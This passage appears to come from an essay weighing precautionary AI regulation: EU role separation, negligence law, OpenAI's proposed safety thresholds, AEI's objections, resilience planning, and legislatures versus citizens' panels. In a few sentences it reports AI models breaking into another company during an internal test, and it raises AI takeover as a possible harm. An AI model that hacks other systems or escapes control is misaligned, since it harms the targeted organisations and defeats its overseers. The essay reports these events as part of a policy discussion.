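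Companies can reduce the problem by separating roles. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says the Code requires different people to oversee risks, own them, support and monitor how they are managed, and provide assurance that the management works. The person who checks a safety case then needn't be the one whose product depends on it, though the same company pays both.

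Courts provide a later and less precise check on companies' precautions. Kierans and colleagues point out that American judges decide negligence by which precautions are reasonable, even if the whole industry takes fewer. In 1932 a court held a tugboat owner liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, although few tugboats carried one. An AI company that skipped an affordable safeguard might lose a case for the same reason. This liability gives companies a good incentive to prevent moderate harms but a weak one to prevent catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage and the courts themselves might not survive.

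Self-assessment therefore doesn't satisfy a reversed burden of proof. It could become part of one if an independent body saw the evidence and could refuse approval. OpenAI has since proposed common rules under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one possible sign of reaching a threshold. Outsiders could compare perplexity across companies more easily than "meaningfully improved assistance". But the proposal leaves open where the first threshold should be and how a company would pass the safety check.

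### The American objection

AEI's essay argues that the precautionary principle can distort priorities, excuse protectionism and stifle innovation. It adds that legislators designed risk-management rules for older AI systems that make predictions from large datasets, and that these rules fit models such as ChatGPT badly because one model can do thousands of different things. The essay recommends separate rules for particular applications, with medical regulators overseeing medical chatbots and financial regulators overseeing financial ones.

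Regulating applications of AI would work well for many harms. A medical regulator knows more about drug doses than an AI office does, and the developer of a harmless game wouldn't have to report on bioweapons risks. But rules for applications don't apply until there is an application, so they wouldn't have covered the internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. To prevent accidents of that kind, some rules have to cover development itself.

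How precaution affects innovation depends on the measure. Drug trials delay useful medicines by years. Kierans and colleagues argue that strict documentation and outside checks on aircraft software helped innovation, because manufacturers knew what they had to do to avoid liability. Neither example is enough to show what would happen with AI. The objection that precaution slows innovation is strongest against broad triggers, such as a computing threshold that covers hundreds of ordinary models, and weakest against rules that apply to a handful of companies with large budgets. AEI criticised the EU's planned AI Liability Directive along with the AI Act, but the objection to the directive matters less since the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

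### Preparing for harm instead of predicting it

Both sides of this dispute want to find the right degree of control over the technology. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) introduces a guide, supported by the Montreal research institute Mila, that starts instead from the people exposed to the technology. Because nobody can reliably estimate many AI risks, the guide suggests that policymakers focus less on predicting harms and more on resilience, which means making society less vulnerable, stopping harm from spreading, and being able to adapt as knowledge improves.

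For instance, a hospital could practise working for a day without its computers. This would better prepare it for an AI-assisted cyberattack, a faulty update or a power cut, and nobody would need to know which was most likely. Resilience measures like this need no trigger, and the hospital doesn't have to wait for a developer to prove anything. They would also help against the accumulating dangers that Vredenburgh describes.

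Resilience fits the Rio version of the principle well, provided the measures are affordable. It has two drawbacks as a replacement for stricter rules. Hospitals, water companies and taxpayers bear the costs, while the developers who create the risk pay nothing extra. Preparation also can't be the only protection against a harm that nobody would survive, although it might make a takeover by AI less likely, for example by making the power grid harder to hack.

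### Who decides what is proportionate?

All of these approaches require someone to judge how much to give up for a given reduction in risk. Suppose engineers find that an extra safeguard would cut the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.2% but delay a useful medical model by a year. Experts can check both figures, but they can't determine from their training whether the lower risk is worth the delay, just as a structural engineer can't determine from hers how much a town should spend on its bridges.

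Legislatures have the authority to decide, and voters can remove legislators who decide badly, but legislatures often find it hard to act on uncertain dangers. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and the governor vetoed it. In May 2025, a paper from a committee of the same legislature described these risks as "speculative and remote" for now but potentially catastrophic, and asked how to weigh them. Later that year, the state adopted a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. By July 2026, fourteen months after the committee's paper, OpenAI's models had broken into another company. AI laws also become outdated quickly, as the EU's computing threshold shows, so legislators have to leave many details to regulators.

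A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, chosen largely at random, who hear from experts on several sides and discuss a question before answering it. Unlike people answering a poll, members would have time to ask what a ten-year delay would mean for cancer patients. But the organisers choose the experts, a panel of a hundred people can be unrepresentative by chance, and voters can't remove its members. For these reasons, a panel is better suited to advising a legislature than to deciding in its place.

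The Code of Practice gives the public a much smaller role. It lists lay interviews, surveys and community consultations among the methods companies may use to gather information about a model's effects, but nothing obliges a company to ask these people how much risk they would accept. Companies that sign the Code will keep writing their own risk criteria until a legislature sets the acceptable level of risk itself. A legislature could do this after consulting a panel, and leave experts at the AI Office to judge whether each model meets that level.
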